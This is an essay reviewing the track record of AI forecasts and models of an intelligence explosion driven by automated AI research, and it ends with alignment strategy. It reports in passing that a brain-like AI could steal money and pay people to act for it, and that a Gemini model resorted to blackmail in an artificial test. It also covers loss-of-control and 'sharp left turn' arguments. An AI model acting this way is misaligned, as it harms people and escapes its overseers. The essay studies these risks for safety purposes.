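Kokotajlo made other predictions by asking what developers could obviously do next with the technology they had, as he explained to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Once models could predict text well, developers could train them to chat. Chatbots could then write notes to themselves while working towards an answer, and several could check one another's work, an arrangement he called a bureaucracy. Developers took all these steps at roughly the times he expected, though he thinks he was lucky with the exact years. An author following the method version of the "no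 vaporware" rule could have made the same predictions.

His worst misses were about society and manufacturing. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to drive political groups onto completely separate online services by 2026. Here too he was extrapolating a trend, but a social one. In 2021 he thought many technology companies were using moderation to favour the left, and he assumed they would continue with better tools. Instead they did this less, and some changed sides.

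Kokotajlo was right that agents would arrive but partly wrong about how developers would train them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and the models to reach expert level by 2025. A program called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, but developers trained the agents of 2025 on programming, mathematics and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a language model to process video games, or how little money companies would make from it.

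Graders can disagree about the same claim. Kokotajlo wrote that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024. The reader who graded the 35 claims counted this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The prediction that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 was marked as a miss, but a commenter on the grading post thought it was exactly right. With only 35 claims, changing the verdict on two moves the share of correct predictions by about six percentage points.

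### "AI 2027"

Most of *AI 2027* is about 2027 and later, but its predictions for 2025 and much of 2026 can now be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that, as of February 2026, overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than its fictional counterpart's did in the scenario, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

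The length of coding tasks that AI could do was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model. It was growing only 66% as fast as on the originally published graph, but that graph contained an error that made the predicted growth too fast.

The overall figure also depends on how the graders combine the measures. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and reported the lower figure. In July, they raised their estimate to about 75% as more data came in. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90%, but part of that rise comes from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench.

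The scenario underestimated how fast revenue would grow. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario projected the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The other misses were mostly about people and institutions. The authors expected the leading American AI company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they put the lead at zero to two months. By August, China's government had not merged its companies' AI projects as it does in the scenario. The authors' largest numerical error was in predicting how many Americans would see AI as an important problem. Some of the correct predictions were easy. For example, they wrote that a leading company would train its model to follow a written specification, which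 was already true when they published.

The predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* show a similar pattern. Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithms to predict artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the rest as undecided. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fall behind, was about competition between companies.

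### Marcus's objection to "AI 2027"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, argued in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, soon after the scenario came out, that it substituted storytelling for forecasting. He pointed out that concrete stories easily impress people, who are bad at judging how likely those stories are. Each added detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable.

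Marcus also thought the scenario never explained how one AI system would lead to the next. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves daily by training on data that its own copies produce. Marcus accepted that this works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but said nobody knew how to produce such data for questions like the effect of a 30% tariff on the world economy. The scenario then describes Agent-3 partly through a briefing for the president, which Marcus saw as a way of changing the subject from technology to politics.

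His last argument was that if the scenario needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, the chance that all eight happen is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, which he called generous but did not derive. If each development had an 80% chance, the total would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The developments also aren't independent, because an AI system that is good at research makes the next advance more likely.

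The calculation does show that a detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, which Kokotajlo accepts. He told Collier that detail is still useful because writing out each step can show an author that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or that its steps don't fit together. Marcus also made the milder point that one late development delays everything after it. The grading so far looks more like this kind of delay than a failure of the whole scenario.

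Marcus's own expectations have had mixed results. He doubted that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later agreed that it was helping a lot with programming but less with the rest of the work. He did worse on mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress AI made the following year. Todd notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

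### Contests and tournaments

Scenarios rarely come with probabilities, so forecasting contests give a clearer test. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised contests in which forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores up to four years ahead. For June 2022, they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13%, but it was about 50%. They were also too low on MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects (57% forecast, 68% actual). They were slightly too high on how well image recognition would withstand deliberately misleading pictures (70% forecast, 67% actual).

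The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the risks it covered, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. This table gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

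| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the results are far from independent, because better language models raised all four scores. The superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Their record here is therefore little evidence of how they would do on a new set of questions about AI.

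The experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Accuracy on the settled questions also didn't correlate with any particular view of the long-term risks, so readers can't use these results to decide whose long-range predictions to trust.

For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The results are much better than those of the earlier contests.

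| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
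| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of their ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of their ranges for revenue did. So they were slightly too cautious about those two benchmarks and very overconfident about revenue.

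Benchmark forecasts may make forecasters look more pessimistic about AI in general than they are. People tend to build benchmarks from problems that current models fail, so scores start low and have room to rise. A group could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right about AI's effect on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters on a later panel were right to expect no large effect on total output or employment by late 2026.

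### Surveys of researchers

In large surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast for when machines could beat humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year isn't much use for planning. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that a researcher can publish good papers on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

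A December 2024 survey asked more than a thousand researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had also thought this unlikely, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

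Forecasters in the latest panel still have long timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AI will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90% of their useful tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert date was 2050, and the median superforecaster date was 2047.

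Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group put the chance of that at 80%. Under that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the chances fall to about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), which would put even odds at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians come from different people's answers, but the headline dates are several years earlier than the group's overall view.

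### Forecasts that were too fast

Many of the failed predictions were too bold, so forecasters could not improve simply by moving every date earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute also found large errors from overly bold forecasts outside AI. In 2022 its superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

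AI predictions also have a long record of missed deadlines. Marcus recalled 2012 predictions that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. By his count, they were available in about ten of the world's 20,000 cities in 2025. He also recalled 2023 promises that models would stop making up facts within months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were:

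- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year

The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, offers a less selective record. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, its graders counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

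A prediction that comes true late can still be more useful than a cautious one. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, and that anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. That rule would not have corrected the older predictions about radiologists and driverless cars, which were wrong by many years.

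Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve on tests more slowly than it did, and to replace people in particular jobs sooner than it has. Revenue is an important exception. It depends on customers finding AI useful, yet even enthusiasts underestimated it.

### Extrapolation against expert judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods on the 38 settled questions: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

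This result covers all the subjects in the tournament, including several that change slowly and rare events that didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks including these is partly why the simple methods did so well. Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of AI benchmarks.

The 2026 panel allows a more direct comparison on AI. Members predicted the longest software task AI could do with 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the figure was 1.5 hours. METR had recently estimated that a similar measure, at 50% reliability, was doubling every 131 days. At that rate, the 80% figure would reach 1.5 × 2^(255/131), or about 5.8 hours, after the 255 days left in the year.

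The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had estimated for the years before 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at just over three hours. The experts had in effect extended a slower trend than the recent data supported. Todd, who had predicted about six hours, wrote in October that this seemed on track.

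He gave the same explanation for many of his own early forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older one, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so extrapolation beat his judgement, but only if the forecaster had picked the faster of two reasonable trends.

Extrapolation also underestimated revenue growth. Many people in the 2025 survey expected revenue to double or triple, in line with earlier growth, but it grew about 4.8-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Although the survey had given them an out-of-date figure for OpenAI, Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct total would still have given only $19.2 billion.

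### Whether predicting a jump paid off

Forecasters who don't predict a jump can still improve their forecasts by reacting to it quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result for 2025, while the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

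Predicting a particular jump in advance has been riskier. *2025 in AI predictions* records one writer's belief that within six months a new line of research would produce a small model about as capable as GPT-4 that learned continuously and could take in effectively unlimited input. This didn't happen. Musk's prediction about AI smarter than any human also required a jump and failed. Schmidt's prediction about mathematics came true, but one success among many public predictions could be luck.

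The most important test is the prediction in *AI 2027* that AI progress would accelerate as AI did more of the research. For a long time, this looked like one of the scenario's weaker predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo rated it behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. METR had also found in an experiment that software developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025.

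In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8, if the 80% refers to a logarithmic scale). They calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

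The scenario therefore did better on this point than its authors' later forecasts. They had moved their dates back during 2025, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo still thought programming would most likely be fully automated in 2029 or later. In August, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4%. On the logarithmic score, a forecast of 20% would have done better than one of 4% by ln(0.20/0.04), or about 1.6.

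After METR's estimate, all the forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, whereas the panel surveyed that spring had given a median date of around 2050 for a similar milestone.

METR's estimate is uncertain, however, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times, and the five-month lead over the scenario would probably disappear. The estimate also covers only one company, so it can't show whether AI research as a whole has sped up as much.

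## Automated research and new learning methods as sources of a jump

Human researchers produced nearly all the progress behind the AI trends described so far, and in recent years they have mostly used one broad method, training large neural networks on data. Anyone who extends those trends assumes neither fact will change enough to matter. But AI systems are now taking over much of the research, and someone may find a far more efficient way for machines to learn.

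### What happens when AI does the research

In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky later compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, a comparison Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Adding uranium to a pile does little until the pile reaches its critical mass, and then the reaction grows much faster than its builders can act. In the same way, AI might improve for years with little effect until it became good enough at improving itself.

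Grace warned against confusing this with the bomb's jump in explosive power, which came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, so the bomb's place among history's largest jumps isn't evidence that AI research will suddenly accelerate.

Economists have a model in which a number, r, is the equivalent of the critical mass. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common version. In it, A is the level of AI software, measured by how much work AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, A doubles r times. Once AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the simplest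 version, these two effects make the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(1 − 1/r).

If r is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software alone doubles AI training efficiency about every 4.5 months. The table starts from that pace, with r = 1.25.

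| Months since AI took over the research | Doublings at the old pace | Doublings with feedback | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 14 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 35 |
| 33 | 7.3 | 21.5 | 64 |

A forecaster would therefore see progress speed up well before seeing anything like a jump. Suppose the company releases a new model every four months. By AI Impacts' formula, the model released after 28 months would be a jump of only about 11 months from the one before, though it would be about 25 months ahead of the original trend. The lead over that trend wouldn't reach ten years until about month 34, when software would be more than ten billion times as efficient as at the start and its efficiency would be doubling roughly every day.

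The model must break down before then, since A becomes infinite after 35 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to help build its successor before the successor can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, growth can be faster than exponential for a while, but A can never become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation adds.

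The generation time is also the weakest part of the comparison with a bomb. In Frisch and Peierls's calculation, neutrons had to multiply for about 56 generations, each lasting four billionths of a second, to split a kilogram of uranium. A large training run takes three months or more, so 56 in a row would take at least 14 years. Developers can improve an existing model much faster by training it further, though nobody knows how much it can improve this way. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would shift from one exponential rate, set by human researchers, to a much faster one set by machines, and would later level off.

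### How suddenly the speedup could begin

The table assumes that research does not speed up on the day AI takes it over, but it might. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000 tokens, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers (give or take a factor of ten), whereas the leading companies employ thousands. If AI systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's, the research workforce could grow a thousandfold or more.

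A workforce of that size achieves little while important tasks still need people. Tadepalli (2026) modelled this bottleneck in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 2.2 times when AI can do 26% of the tasks, 6 times at 50% and 370 times at 90%.

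Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. This threshold effect is probably the most likely way for automated research to cause an abrupt change. A forecaster who saw the share of automated work rising steadily could anticipate the change, but one who tracked only the pace of AI progress might get little warning.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. They come from several studies that compared past growth in research effort with past improvements in software. The table gives some of those that Tadepalli collected, including two from 2025: Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

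| Area | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the computing needed to run AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates and calculated that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But those averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If r stayed at about 1.39 but a larger workforce brought only proportional gains, the tenfold speedup would take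 about 23 months.

The data behind these estimates is poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas that spread between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work on computer vision. As an alternative, they used OpenAI's growth. On a logarithmic scale, they put annual growth at about 1.3 for its computing power, 0.85 for its staff and 1.1 for the efficiency of AI software. If computing gets two thirds of the weight and staff one third, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

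The main objection to the feedback model is that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Ho and Whitfill considered a case where computing accounts for two thirds of research input and its supply stays fixed. The feedback then works only through the remaining third, which cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value. Even the highest estimate in the table falls from 1.89 to 0.63, so progress slows down instead of speeding up.

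Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their baseline model, extra researchers appeared to be a good substitute for computing power. But when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI models, extra researchers were almost no substitute. They could not determine from the data which model was right.

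In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) answered this kind of objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. That helps if researchers keep running the same kind of experiments. But if experiments must keep pace with the largest models, better algorithms alone don't remove the bottleneck, because they make the largest models more capable by the same factor and so raise the standard experiments have to match. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models.

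In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to quickly become cheaper to run and quickly take on new research tasks. Both happened fast enough in only 49% of 200,000 simulations, even though the model leaves out computing power for experiments and training. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates. The biggest uncertainty was how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for that rate, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

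### What AI companies reported in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, as Chan and colleagues note. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It hasn't published the categories or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

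The rise was very fast, but its effect on research was smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. That is consistent with Tadepalli's limit of about 2.2 times at 26% automation, although the two studies may define an automated task slightly differently.

People may still be better at choosing what to work on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Better choices would also ease the computing bottleneck, because a researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others do from two needs half as much computing power.

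Automating some of the work also moves the bottleneck to the work that remains. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If review takes a fifth of the total time, making everything else instant speeds up the process only fivefold.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing. They calculated that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure since coding agents arrived at about 9%, but called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and thought the feedback was getting stronger. METR's later finding that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical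 rate is consistent with stronger feedback, but a one-off doubling of speed is possible even if r is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts". AI is probably better at some parts of the work, such as making code run faster on existing chips, than at others, such as designing new kinds of network. Code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Progress would accelerate until AI had used up such gains and then slow again. A scenario author who extended the first year of a spurt over five years would greatly overestimate progress.

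### A learning method that needs far less computing power

Automated research would start from today's methods, but Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that might learn as the brain does, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the real danger is a method nobody has found yet. The human brain can master unfamiliar subjects and invent whole sciences, so at least one learning method can do this. Byrnes thinks its core is fairly simple and that a machine using it might need no more than about one chip to match a person.

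The argument for a jump contrasts language models with brain-like systems. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so even a weak one is useful, and the public can watch them improve. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so its early versions would look like failed experiments. By the time one did anything impressive, researchers would have solved most of the hard problems. Byrnes guessed that going from there to AI far better than people at nearly everything might take no more than 30 person-years of research, or one year for thirty people.

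Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about the early versions. He expects researchers to find an incomplete form of any new method first and combine it with language models, so its benefits would at least partly blend into existing trends. The first useful systems would also probably need a huge amount of computing power. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

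History gives some support to each side. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, went from beginner to superhuman in less than a day. But a game scores every attempt accurately and losing does no harm, whereas a system learning biology or engineering has to wait for experiments. Deep learning was also a new method in image recognition, and AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of its trend. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, which is closer to what Greenblatt expects.

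None of these cases rules out Byrnes's scenario, because all of them involve methods less general than the brain's. The brain's existence proves that such a method is possible, but is almost no help in predicting when someone will find one. Critics also point out that a system that suddenly became brilliant would still depend on human power stations and factories. Byrnes replied that it could earn or steal money within weeks and pay people to do what it needed.

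### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about these questions for years. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. People call this a slow takeoff, although a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. He reasoned that before anyone built AI that was excellent at improving itself, someone would build AI that was mediocre at it, and companies would already be using that AI as fully as they could.

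Yudkowsky expected AI to have a much smaller effect on the economy before the decisive advance. He thought a system could cross some threshold of ability and then improve too quickly for the economy to change first. He also thought that trends might continue or break, and that someone can always find a smooth curve afterwards that fits what happened.

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. This was difficult because they disagreed mainly about what would happen shortly before superhuman AI arrived, and expected much the same things until then. Christiano wanted probabilities from Yudkowsky so that he could earn credit each time nothing strange happened. Yudkowsky was reluctant to give them because he mainly believed that surprises were more common than Christiano thought, and did not predict specific ones.

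Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first said less than 4%, then looked through ten years of problems, found them easier than he remembered and raised his figure to 8%.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had previously trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is a modest change. Christiano had calculated that if he gave 4% and Yudkowsky 12% to each of eight such events, and none of them happened, the results would favour Christiano by about the same factor. Christiano also gave only a 4% chance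 that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. The problem left unsolved in 2025 was the sixth, which is usually the hardest.

Neither prediction has fully matched later events. AI began speeding up AI research while people still did most of it, as Christiano's argument implies, and the measured trends have steepened without an obvious jump. But the economy is nowhere near doubling in four years. If AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, as *AI 2027* now forecasts, Christiano will probably have been right that weaker systems would come first but wrong that their effects would show in the world economy. The sudden results on matrix multiplication and the hardened computer network fit Yudkowsky's prediction better, although each was an advance in one field and neither set off a general takeoff.

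### Which versions of the rule allow these mechanisms

The parts version of the "no vaporware" rule allows automated research, since companies already use AI for much of it. The method version also allows it, as long as the automated researchers only improve the current kind of neural network. The method version would stop applying if they discovered a different learning method, which a vastly larger research workforce might do.

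The trend version excludes the feedback because all the feedback does is change the measured rate. An author could add an acceleration once it appeared in the data. In the example with r at 1.25, that would still leave time to react, because the lead after a year is only two months. The trend version can also overestimate progress. Past progress depended on research staff at the leading companies growing about 2.3-fold a year, according to the figures Tadepalli used. If hiring slowed and AI didn't make up the difference, progress would slow too.

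The method version excludes Byrnes's brain-like method by definition. The trend version allows new inventions but only the usual amount of progress, so it excludes an invention that makes most of today's computing power unnecessary. Whether the parts version excludes the method depends on what counts as being in development. Some researchers are already trying to copy the brain's learning methods, but citing them would be like citing Szilard's speculative 1934 patent. If an author waits for a system that clearly works before including the method, and Byrnes is right about the 30 person-years, there could be a year or less of warning.

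## What each approach offers alignment preparation

Alignment researchers who plan from scenarios built only on existing technology will mostly work on today's models. They can test their ideas on these models, but the results may not apply to a very different system. Researchers who prepare for a very different system have nothing to test on, and that system may never arrive.

### The case for preparing with existing technology

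In 2016, Christiano urged alignment researchers to focus on "prosaic" AI, his term for human-level AI that developers build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. It would come from familiar learning algorithms and much more computing power. His advice applies the method version of the "no vaporware" rule to research planning.

Christiano argued that researchers would gain little by delaying alignment work. By definition, prosaic AI involves no big surprises, so developers are unlikely to stumble on a way to align it while building it. Not knowing the details of the design is also a limited handicap. If there are four equally likely designs, each needing a completely different alignment method, a researcher who picks one has a one in four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would therefore make the work at most four times as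 productive.

Ten years later, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano judged his old description, written before the transformer was invented, a good account of AI in 2026. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be no larger than those of the past ten years. He was judging his own forecast, but the method version has clearly served alignment researchers well over that decade.

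Karnofsky also argues for nearcasting on the grounds that an early arrival would involve the most familiar methods and leave the least time to prepare. Suppose early arrival has a 25% chance, and an hour of alignment work now is worth ten times as much if arrival is early than if it is not, roughly the ratio Christiano guessed in 2016. Early arrival then accounts for (0.25 × 10)/(0.25 × 10 + 0.75), or about 77%, of the work's expected value. Early arrival has also become less remote. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of rapidly improving AI in the very near term.

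But the time to prepare could be just as short if someone discovers the kind of brain-like learning method Byrnes expects. The advantage of preparing for familiar technology is that researchers know what to work on.

Researchers who work with existing technology can also find out when they are wrong. For example, developers often train a model on example answers written by another model, called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that deleting the examples that show bad habits is often a surprisingly poor way to stop those habits from spreading to the new model. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers stopped a Gemini model from resorting to blackmail in an artificial test, but deleting the questions did not. This would have been hard to predict without experiments.

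Two leading teams in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, have moved towards this kind of work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of problems where experiments can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

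### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument against relying on current methods. He expects some AI system to eventually become good at reasoning about almost anything, including subjects far from its training. He thinks its abilities will then carry over to new situations much better than its alignment will. He called this the "sharp left turn".

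Soares argues that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. Engineers with false beliefs about physics build bridges that fall down, so they have to learn better physics. An AI system with slightly wrong goals gets no such correction, because it can pursue them with perfectly accurate beliefs. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time human desires led people to do that fairly well. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception and could satisfy the same desires without having children.

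If he is right, alignment methods could pass every test until the turn and then all fail at once. An author could follow the method version of the rule, get the technology exactly right, and still wrongly assume the safety methods would keep working.

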